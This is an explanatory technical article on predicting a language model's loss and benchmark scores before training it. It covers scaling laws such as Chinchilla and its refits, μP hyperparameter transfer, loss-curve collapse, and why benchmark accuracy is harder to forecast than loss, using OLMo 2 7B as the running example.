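# Predicting a language model's capabilities from its training data and hyperparameters without training it

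## What would it mean to simulate a model's capabilities without training it?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers choose a body of text, a network design and some settings, train the model for what may be months, and then test it to find out what it can do. Predicting a model's capabilities without training it means working out some of those test results beforehand, for less than the training run would cost. Developers want such forecasts so that they can compare many designs and train only one. Forecasts also matter for safety. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that current methods produce systems that often fail in ways their developers did not expect.

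### What happens in a training run

Text enters a model as a sequence of tokens: common words, fragments of rarer ones, punctuation marks. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 1/2 costs 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 costs 4.6. The average penalty over many tokens is the loss:

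L(w) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; w)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token and w is the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. A network that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a loss of 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000, and training lowers the loss below that.

It does so by means of the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone grew a little, so moving every weight a short distance in the opposite direction lowers the loss:

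w(t+1) = w(t) − learning rate × gradient of L at w(t)

Computing the loss on the whole corpus at every step would be too slow, so each step uses the next batch, a small portion of the text. Developers refine the rule for updating weights but keep the same cycle. The popular Adam family of optimizers, for instance, rescales each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients.

Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose, such as network size, learning rate and batch size. A random number generator supplies the initial weights and shuffles the text, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. The specification of a run consists of the data and their order, the architecture, the optimizer, the hyperparameters and the seed. It determines every weight of the finished model, apart from rounding differences between machines.

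### An example with nothing hidden

OLMo 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good test case because outsiders can inspect all of it. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released the weights, training text, code, logs and thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The model is small by 2026 standards, and Ai2 has moved on to newer ones, but the makers of the strongest models publish nothing comparable.

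Its specification is easy to summarize. The training text contains 3.90 trillion tokens, including 3.71 trillion from web pages, 83 billion from computer code, and only 3.7 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The network has 32 layers. Its initial weights are drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. The learning rate rises to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and then declines along a cosine curve. The last checkpoint of this stage in AI2's *OLMo* code repository is from step 928,646.

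The target run, meaning the run whose outcome somebody wants to know in advance, has to be defined exactly. For example, Ai2 planned to lower one model's learning rate over 5 trillion tokens but ended that stage of training after 3.9 trillion, when the rate was still too high for a finished model. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to forecast this model's test scores, so they trained it on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate to a tenth of its peak. The target run includes this extra training and has about 7 billion weights and 4 trillion tokens.

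Every ingredient of that run is public, and so is the rule that combines them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that this is rare among complex systems. Researchers usually have to infer a system's equations of motion from observation, but in deep learning they know the equations from the start and can record every weight and gradient. Simon and colleagues identify complexity as the obstacle. The gradient at step 500,000 depends on the current weights, which depend on all 499,999 earlier updates. Each update changes billions of weights that affect one another nonlinearly, so there is no obvious way to calculate the later weights without computing the earlier updates.

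The effect of one detail of the specification can also depend on others. While investigating sudden jumps in the loss, Walsh and colleagues found that a long repetitive string of tokens could coincide with a jump under one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle. The same string could also destabilize a larger model without affecting a smaller one.

None of this rules out prediction. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, and Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to work the same way, using summary quantities. Whether a given property of a model can be predicted this way therefore depends largely on whether summary quantities are enough to determine it, as they are for a gas's pressure but not for the path of a single molecule.

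### Four choices that define the problem

A claim to predict a model's capabilities means little unless it specifies what is being predicted, from what information, with how much compute, and how accurately.

The target matters most. Somebody about to start the OLMo 2 7B run might want to know any of the following, in rough order of difficulty:

1. The final loss. What average penalty will the model incur on ordinary text that it has not seen?
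2. A benchmark score. What share of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, will it get right?
3. The answer to one question. An item in HellaSwag, a test of everyday sense, describes a woman with a bucket and a dog that is dodging its bath. Will the model prefer the correct continuation, "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again", to one in which she climbs into the tub as well?
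4. A mechanism inside the network. Will it form an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it there? In which layer, and at what step?
5. A rare behaviour. Does any prompt, however odd, make the model recite a particular person's home address from one of those web pages?

A model's loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, so most random errors cancel out. A benchmark score averages over fewer items, and each is marked either right or wrong. In ranked classification, the format Bhagia and colleagues use, the tester computes the model's loss per byte on each candidate answer and counts the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. A tiny change in one of these losses can turn a wrong answer into a right one. In another common format, the prompt lists the candidates and the model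 picks a letter. The two formats can give different scores on the same questions, so a forecast of an MMLU score has to specify the format.

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so a forecast that the model will get 80 percent of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions right could be exactly correct without identifying which 8,000 or so those are.

Forecasts of a model's mechanisms are hard to check because interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, as Simon and colleagues note. For rare behaviours, even training the model does not settle whether the forecast was right. A behaviour that occurs on one prompt in a billion has almost no effect on the loss or any benchmark score, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that no finite set of tests can fully capture how a model will behave.

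Forecasters also differ in the information they use. Many begin with proxy runs, which are smaller or shorter runs of the same recipe. They fit a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as the model and its data grow, to the results and extend it to the target run. Others train a predictor on records of past runs, which may have used quite different settings. Still others use the beginning of the target run itself. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 682 real training runs and gave each forecaster the first 20 percent of a run, along with its settings, a description and excerpts of the code. For OLMo 2 7B, that would mean waiting until about step 186,000. The strictest rule allows only the specification, so the forecaster has to calculate the outcome from it.

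Whatever the rule, it must keep the answer out of the input, which is difficult. Training runs often branch off from one another, so Zhao and colleagues made sure that runs with shared history were never split between the training and test sets. Someone who had already seen the results of OLMo 2 13B, which was trained on the same mixture of text as OLMo 2 7B, would have a large advantage in predicting the smaller model's capabilities. A language model asked to predict those capabilities today may also have been trained on the paper that reports them.

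Cost enters because there is one method that always works. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, define a training-run simulator as a function that takes the list of examples used at each step, together with the starting loss on some test example, and returns a predicted loss for every later step:

S(c, L₀) → L̂₁, L̂₂, …, L̂_T

Here c is the list of examples and T is the number of steps. They observe that actually running the training meets this definition perfectly but is generally too slow to be useful, so they ask for a simulator that is orders of magnitude faster.

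A simulation should take less computation than the target run, which required about 1.6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. This figure uses the standard approximation of six operations per weight per token, with 6.89 billion weights and 3.95 trillion tokens. Walsh and colleagues estimate that pretraining OLMo 2 7B used 131 megawatt-hours of electricity for the processors alone.

The compute counted for a predictor should include the compute used to build it. The sixteen proxy models of Bhagia and colleagues took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 3.2 percent of the target run. The simulator of Guu and colleagues produces a prediction in milliseconds, but it must first learn from earlier runs, and it needs roughly two training steps for every training example. The OLMo 2 text fills about 950 million sequences, so applying the simulator directly would take 1.9 billion steps, about 2,000 times as many as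 the run it would replace. Guu and colleagues designed it for fine-tuning, where developers retrain often and runs are short, and they name pretraining as an exception. Using a lot of compute to build a predictor can still be worthwhile if it then serves for many runs.

One must also decide how much error to accept, and the right measure depends on the use. A developer choosing between two mixtures of text needs only their order, so a forecast that is ten points too low for both does no harm. Somebody deciding whether a model is safe to build needs an accurate estimate of the score itself. Bhagia and colleagues report the error as a percentage of the true score. Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast with a baseline that repeats the last value seen; a forecaster that does no better gets a skill of zero, and a perfect one gets 1. Forecasts should be compared with a baseline of this kind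 because blind guessing earns about 25 percent on a test with four options per question, and many small models score close to that.

A forecast may also be a single number or a distribution. Zhao and colleagues ask for the 10th percentile, a middle value and the 90th percentile. A forecaster who doesn't know the random seed can at most predict a distribution for a single run. For example, after the main stage of training OLMo 2 7B, Ai2 ran a short second stage three times from the same checkpoint, using the seeds 42, 42069 and 666 to change only the order of the data. It then averaged the three sets of weights into the final model.

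### Predicting and explaining

It is tempting to assume that whoever can predict a training run must understand it, and the other way round. The statistician Galit Shmueli argued against both assumptions. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces the confusion to an influential 1948 account of science by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, which treated explanation and prediction as the same thing. Her counterargument rests on a standard breakdown of the expected squared error of a forecast:

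expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂)

Var(Y) is the scatter in the outcome that would remain even with the right formula and exact constants. For a forecaster who doesn't know the seed, it is the variation from one seed to another. The bias comes from using the wrong formula, and the last term comes from estimating the formula's constants from limited data. A true theory may have too many constants to estimate accurately from a few proxy runs, and a simpler but false formula can then forecast better. Shmueli works through an example. So a curve fitted to the losses of sixteen small models can predict the loss of a seventeenth very well, even though it doesn't describe how any of them work.

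It is just as possible to understand a trained network without having been able to predict it. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and then subtract twelve, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represents numbers as waves. As Sharkey and colleagues recount, researchers understood this only in retrospect, when they could explain the finished network in detail.

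Predicting how a trained network will behave is a different task from predicting which mechanisms a training run will produce. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as the ability to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, from knowledge of its mechanisms. This requires a trained network to study. They list the second task among the field's open problems. It would require an account of how a network's internal structure changes during training, whereas most existing work describes the structure at the end. Simon and colleagues hope that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, will help supply that account.

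How much this matters depends on what is being predicted. Loss and many benchmark scores can be measured on every proxy run, so a curve can be fitted to them, and a developer planning a budget may not care why the curve has its shape. But a fitted curve doesn't show where it will stop being accurate. For a mechanism or rare behaviour that hasn't yet appeared in any smaller run, there is no curve to extend, so a forecast would have to come from knowing how training produces it.

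## How well do small training runs predict the loss of a large one?

Final loss is the easiest of the five targets to predict. Developers usually fit a curve to the losses of small proxy runs and extend it to the large run. If the set of proxy runs is carefully designed, the error can be well under 1 percent, although a small percentage error in loss is less impressive than it sounds.

### The formula

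Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the most widely used curve:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training would let a model predict with certainty what name a novelist will give a new character. A/N^α is the loss added by using a finite network, which would remain even if training were perfect. B/D^β is the loss added by training for finitely many steps on a finite sample of text.

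The exponents α and β determine how quickly the penalties shrink. If α is 0.34, each doubling of the model multiplies the second term by 2^−0.34, or about 0.79, whether the model has a hundred million weights or a hundred billion. A forecaster assumes that this ratio stays the same beyond the largest proxy run.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They searched numerically for the five constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones, using an error measure that limits the influence of outlying runs. The search gave E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

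Chinchilla, the model they went on to build, has 70 billion weights and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

- size penalty: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392 = 0.0852
- data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849 = 0.1423
- predicted loss: 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 = 1.921

A loss of 1.921 means that the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 15 percent. The same formula predicts a loss of 1.967 for Gopher, an older model with 280 billion weights, trained on only 300 billion tokens. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, so the formula predicts a lower loss from spending that compute on a smaller model and more data. Chinchilla, the smaller model, did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

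The formula replaced an earlier law, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, that fitted loss as a pure power of compute with no floor. The exponent was 0.050, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Kaplan's group advised spending a tenfold budget increase on a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data, while Hoffmann and colleagues advised raising both by the same factor. Hoffmann's group trained one model of each recommended size with 10²¹ operations, and their 2.8-billion-weight model beat the 4.7-billion-weight model based on Kaplan's advice.

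Hoffmann et al. traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan's group to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's group had used one schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, while the rate was still high. Those losses were higher than a short run would have reached if its learning rate had fully decayed, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

### The constants are less certain than the forecast

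In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published their data, so Besiroglu's team recovered 240 runs from a scatter plot, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. Their constants differed from the published ones for two reasons. The original paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The original search also stopped too early, because the program averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them.

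For Chinchilla, the three sets of constants give the following losses:

| Constants | Floor E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.6900 | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 0.0852 | 0.1423 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |

The total losses agree to within 3 percent, but the refit nearly halves the unrounded data penalty and raises the floor, E, by most of the difference. E is therefore an uncertain estimate of the true unpredictability of text, since two fits can predict similar losses for the models that people have trained but different losses with unlimited data.

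It also matters for planning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to weights varies with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so the ratio stays constant only if α and β are equal. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per weight at Chinchilla's scale. The refit implies about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used, based on two other estimation methods.

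### How far extrapolation has reached

The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any of that run's results, and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate and shows GPT-4's loss falling on the curve, but it gives no figure for the error. It also doesn't disclose the model's size or data, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise.

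Outsiders can inspect a more recent forecast from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. Marin registered the forecast for the largest model in its Delphi family before seeing the result. That model has 25 billion weights and 600 billion training tokens, and its training took 10²³ operations, roughly 60 percent as many as OLMo 2 7B. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2 percent of the final loss, using a fit that took 300 times less compute than the run. On a loss of 2, that is an error of 0.004. This is a single success, and it extrapolated less far than OpenAI's forecast, but it is far better documented.

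Extrapolation is usually less accurate for model families that weren't designed for it. Leshem Choshen, Yang Zhang and Jacob Andreas fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 models from 40 families in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. According to MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, they expect an error of about 4 percent at best, because of variation between random seeds, and consider predictions with errors of up to 20 percent still useful for some decisions. Marin's result shows that the error can be lower than 4 percent.

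A 4 percent error in Chinchilla's loss would be about 0.08, which is as much as the entire penalty for the model's finite size and more than the predicted gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. Most of the loss is an irreducible floor that barely changes from one large model to the next, so even a poor estimate of the rest gives a small percentage error.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that the effect of uncertainty about an exponent grows in proportion to the logarithm of the distance extrapolated. Besiroglu and colleagues give α a standard error of 0.02. An error of that size changes the size penalty by 12 percent when a model is 300 times larger than the proxies, and by 20 percent when it is 10,000 times larger. These figures assume that the formula is right. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula describes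 Hoffmann's own runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts held-out larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

Part of the trouble is the plus sign between the two penalties. It implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined 404 runs and found that larger models gain more. They therefore raised the sum of the penalties to a fitted power k:

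L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting k to 1 recovers the old formula. On their own grid of 134 runs at Meta, the average errors, in percent of the loss, were:

| Runs to be predicted | k = 1 | k fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the range of the fit | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond the range in both | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The last row is based on only three runs, each with about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid. On the other collection of runs, the far-extrapolation error fell only slightly, from 2.46 to 2.31 percent. The extra constant clearly helps near the edges of the data, but it is less certain that it helps far beyond them.

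The coupled formula also changes which proxy runs are worth doing. Videau and colleagues fitted it using only small models trained for various lengths and larger models trained briefly, which took about a fifth of the compute of their full grid. Its error on far extrapolation was 1.15 percent, against 14.63 percent for the additive formula on the same runs. Choshen's group recommends starting with five models spread across a range of sizes, adding checkpoints from the middle of each run, and discarding anything from the first 10 billion tokens. If there is enough compute, they suggest training the target model on about 30 percent of its data and extrapolating from there. This takes less compute than finishing the run, but the forecast is no longer made before training begins.

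### How hyperparameters enter

The formula's only inputs are the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D, so it applies only to runs whose other hyperparameters are well tuned. A bad learning rate can make the loss much higher than the formula predicts, and the forecaster has to find good settings separately.

Predicting a large model's loss is hardest from the smallest models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it predicted accurately only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters: 7.9 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character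 of the best loss at 4 million weights, against 28.1 percent at 134 million. Earlier researchers had concluded that models this small don't follow scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues argue that most had not tuned them enough, though they warn that extrapolating from such models compounds small errors.

The large model also needs good settings, but training it hundreds of times to find them would be too expensive. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) offers a way to find them on a small model and copy them to the large one. Copying is difficult in networks set up the usual way because the best learning rate depends on width, the number of values each layer passes to the next. In one of the paper's experiments, the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192, and the rate that suited the narrowest network worked very badly on the widest.

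A tiny network of width n shows why. It multiplies an input x by each of n weights U, then combines the results using n further weights V, so its output is (V·U)x. Conventionally, the entries of U start at a size of about 1 and those of V at about 1/√n. The n products in V·U have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves an output of moderate size. One training step then adds a small multiple θ of U to V, and the same multiple of V to U. The output now includes the term θ(U·U)x. U·U is a sum of n squares, which cannot cancel, so this term is about θn times x. If θ stays the same, a step that changes the output slightly at width 100 changes it about a hundred times as much at width 10,000.

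The maximal update parametrization, or μP, prevents the explosion by adjusting each layer separately, since lowering the learning rate everywhere would leave some layers hardly learning. In the example, it starts V at a size of 1/n, divides V's learning rate by n and multiplies U's by n. The term that exploded becomes θ(U·U)/n, which is about θ at any width, and the other terms stay moderate too. A training step then has nearly the same effect on networks of different widths. As width grows, the graph of final loss against learning rate approaches a fixed curve with a fixed lowest point, so a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also suits a wide one.

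Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights this way and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the pretraining. The theory covers transfer across width, but only experiments support transfer across depth, batch size and length of training. Settings that limit overfitting, such as weight decay, don't transfer.

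Developers fill these gaps with fitted rules. Marin, for instance, multiplies its learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3 for a run of T tokens, where T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the 600-billion-token run, this factor alone cuts the rate to about a fifth. Simon and colleagues count such work as evidence that a theory of training is possible, since a hyperparameter whose effect is understood no longer has to be simulated.

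### Predicting the whole loss curve

The learning rate usually changes during a run. While it is high, noisy updates keep the weights from settling at a lower loss, so the loss drops quickly once the rate falls. Ai2's unfinished model therefore needed another 50 billion tokens of training at a falling rate before anyone could compare it with a forecast.

Howe Tissue and colleagues proposed a formula for this effect in 2024. One term falls as a power of the sum of the learning rates so far, and a second lowers the predicted loss further as the learning rate comes down. In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025), Luo and colleagues refined the idea by combining several power laws. They fitted their law to at most three runs, with constant, cosine and two-stage schedules. It accurately predicted the loss curves of schedules they had left out, including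 ones that hold the rate steady before a final decline, and was accurate enough for them to search for better schedules without training a model on each candidate. Laws of this kind predict the effect of the schedule while the rest of the specification stays fixed, so they complement Hoffmann's formula.

Loss curves also turn out to have a common shape across model sizes. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled each curve so that both the length of the run and the final loss above the floor equalled 1:

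ℓ(x) = (loss after a fraction x of training − floor) / (final loss − floor)

The rescaled loss curves of models with 10 to 80 million weights lay on top of one another. In runs where the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves of models of different sizes differed less than those of two same-size models trained with different random seeds, for up to the last half of training.

For a constant learning rate, Qiu and colleagues derive this from the scaling law itself. Suppose that the loss above the floor is t^−μ + p^−ν for t tokens and p weights, in suitable units. Dividing a fixed amount of compute in the best way requires μt^−μ = νp^−ν, so the two penalties always keep the same ratio r = ν/μ. Substituting this into the definition gives:

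ℓ(x) = (r·x^−μ + 1) / (r + 1)

The model's size has cancelled out. If developers scale the data at the wrong rate, the model's size no longer cancels and the curves separate, even when the final losses look almost unaffected.

Those were small models trained on chess games and on sequences of image data. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same regularity in language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion weights at the chip maker Cerebras. The curves coincided when the models had the same shape of learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per weight, and the same fraction of the run over which the optimizer in effect averages its updates. Meta's Llama 2 models differ from one another in the last two, and their curves do not coincide.

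A developer can therefore estimate the final loss of a large run by comparing the early part of its rescaled loss curve with the curve of a small run. The comparison can also reveal faults early. In a run with 1.8 billion weights, a numerical error made the rescaled curve deviate from the expected one long before the raw loss visibly rose, after 90 percent of training.

### What the formula leaves out

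Hoffmann's formula includes the training text only as a number of tokens. The text's other properties, such as its subject matter and quality, affect the fitted constants. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) therefore had to refit the constants for models trained on C4, a public collection of web pages. For a model of Chinchilla's size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of such text, the new fit gives a loss of 2.02, compared with 1.92 and 1.97 from the two fits to DeepMind's mixture. Chinchilla's constants can't be reused to forecast the loss of OLMo 2 7B either, because a different tokenizer also changes how much text each prediction covers.

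Some conclusions carry over to other datasets. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4 and on computer code, and both times found that model size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate. But that advice depends only on how the exponents compare with each other, and forecasting the loss requires all five constants.

Newer laws account for some properties of the data. *InfoLaw* (2026) includes the quality of a mixture and the amount of repetition. For models of up to 7 billion weights trained on new mixtures, it predicted the loss with an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum error of 0.96 percent. Those mixtures only sampled the same data in new proportions, so text of a new kind would still need new proxy runs.

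The formula also doesn't explain why the loss falls as it does. Hoffmann and colleagues motivated its three terms with classical results on approximation and optimization, but those results concern much simpler settings and suggest exponents of 1/2, while the measured exponents were 0.34 and 0.28. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the orbits accurately decades before Newton derived them from gravity.

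## Does the loss determine which tasks a model can do?

To predict OLMo 2 7B's MMLU score from a forecast of its loss, a forecaster also needs a relation between loss and test scores. Several groups have fitted such relations and predicted benchmark scores to within a few points. But the relations hold for only some tasks, and they change when the training text changes.

### From size to loss, and from loss to score

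The forecast that Bhagia and colleagues made for OLMo 2 goes in two steps. The first predicts the task loss, which is the model's average loss on the correct answers alone, given the questions. For this they reuse Hoffmann's formula, with new constants for each task. The second step converts the task loss L into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

When the task loss L is high, accuracy stays near b, the score from guessing. As L falls past the midpoint L₀, accuracy rises towards a ceiling of a + b, and k sets how steeply it rises.

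The shape of this curve explains much of why such forecasts succeed or fail. Suppose that guessing earns 25 percent, the ceiling is 95 percent, the midpoint is at a loss of 0.8, and k is 10. Lowering the loss from 1.2 to 1.1 then raises accuracy by only 2 points, from 26 to 28 percent, while lowering it from 0.85 to 0.75 raises accuracy by 17 points. Near the midpoint, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by 3.5 points. If every small model is on the flat part of the curve near guessing, their scores contain almost no information about the loss at which accuracy starts to climb.

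Bhagia and colleagues call their sixteen proxy models a ladder. They trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion weights, each on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per weight. They also used the ladder to forecast a second target, OLMo 2 13B. Training the ladder took 1.3 percent of the compute used to train that model. The ladder's largest run used about 2 × 10²¹ operations, and the two target runs used roughly 80 and 200 times as many.

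The predicted accuracy was within 2 points of the true accuracy for both targets on four of the eight tasks: MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (questions about everyday physical objects) and Social IQa (questions about social situations). On the other four, which included two sets of school science questions, the average error was 6.9 points. Errors tended to be large on tasks where a model's score varied a lot from one checkpoint to the next. A forecaster can measure this noise on the ladder before making any predictions.

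All of these scores come from ranked classification. The two-step method fails when the model has to pick a letter instead. Models as small as those on the ladder mostly score at chance in that format, so the second step has no trend to fit.

### How many tasks scale predictably?

Eight tasks are a small sample, and Ai2 chose them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted score against loss for 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested their models a year earlier. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, were too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

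The 39 percent figure depends on what counts as predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho tested whether the score is linear in a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. A task whose score follows a sigmoid fails this test, and they class it as a breakthrough because they consider such curves hard to extrapolate. Bhagia's method could in principle predict some of those tasks if the ladder reaches the steep part of the curve, but it could not predict a task with no trend. Gadre's group had already found individual tasks hard to predict and the average over many tasks much easier, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

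A second finding is harder to attribute to definitions. Models trained on different text have to be compared by their loss on a common validation set, and the choice of set can decide the result. Gadre's group had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, a different collection consisting largely of web text. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same law on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared far better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better with one validation set and C4 with the other.

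Both plots showed the same models and answers, and only the horizontal axis differed. A model that has seen little code has a high loss on code, but that loss is a poor measure of how well it understands everyday situations, so the model looks surprisingly good at HellaSwag for its loss on code.

Laws also differed between research groups. Of the ten tasks that appear both in Gadre's study and in one by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, three behaved differently. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's study but followed a clean law in Magnusson's. One difference was that Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models showed no trend, apparently because their losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusions to current practice and leave open the possibility that better techniques could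 overcome these problems.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Part of the difficulty comes from how tests are scored. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models scored close to zero or to chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent, which worried people who wanted to predict what a larger model would do. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

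Take a task whose answer is ten tokens long and which gives no credit unless all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises steadily, the score behaves like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
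| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

On a test of 100 questions, scores will probably be zero at first and then jump, while the probability of each correct token rises steadily throughout. Using more questions also helps, because a larger test can distinguish a success rate of 0.1 percent from zero.

Continuous metrics partly explain sudden jumps in performance and give forecasters a smoother curve to extrapolate. But a user who needs a working program cares whether the whole program runs, and success on that measure does jump, so the forecaster has to convert the extrapolated score back into a success rate. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also reported in 2024 that, even with continuous metrics, performance on some tasks stays at chance until the pretraining loss falls below a certain threshold.

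*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies where predictability is lost on multiple-choice tests by following each question through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a mark. The calculation starts with the log probability of the correct answer, and exponentiating gives the probability. Dividing this by the total probability of all the listed answers gives the correct answer's share. The model gets the mark if that share is larger than any other listed answer's.

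A larger model can have a lower loss on the correct answer than a small model and still get the question wrong, as an invented example shows. The small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02, one wrong answer 0.01, and two others 0.005 each. The correct answer has half of the total, so the model picks it. The larger model gives the correct answer 0.04, which lowers the loss on that answer from 3.9 to 3.2. But it gives the first wrong answer 0.05, perhaps because it has learned that the phrase is common. With the other two unchanged, the correct answer's share drops to 40 percent, and the larger model picks the first wrong answer, which has 50 percent.

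Schaeffer and colleagues measured how often the probabilities of wrong answers weaken the link between training compute and benchmark results, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they computed the correlation between training compute and the model's result. On ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when the result was the log probability of the correct answer. When the result was the correct answer's share of the total probability of the listed answers, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for only 40 percent. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, a continuous metric that some had proposed as a remedy, did not help, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

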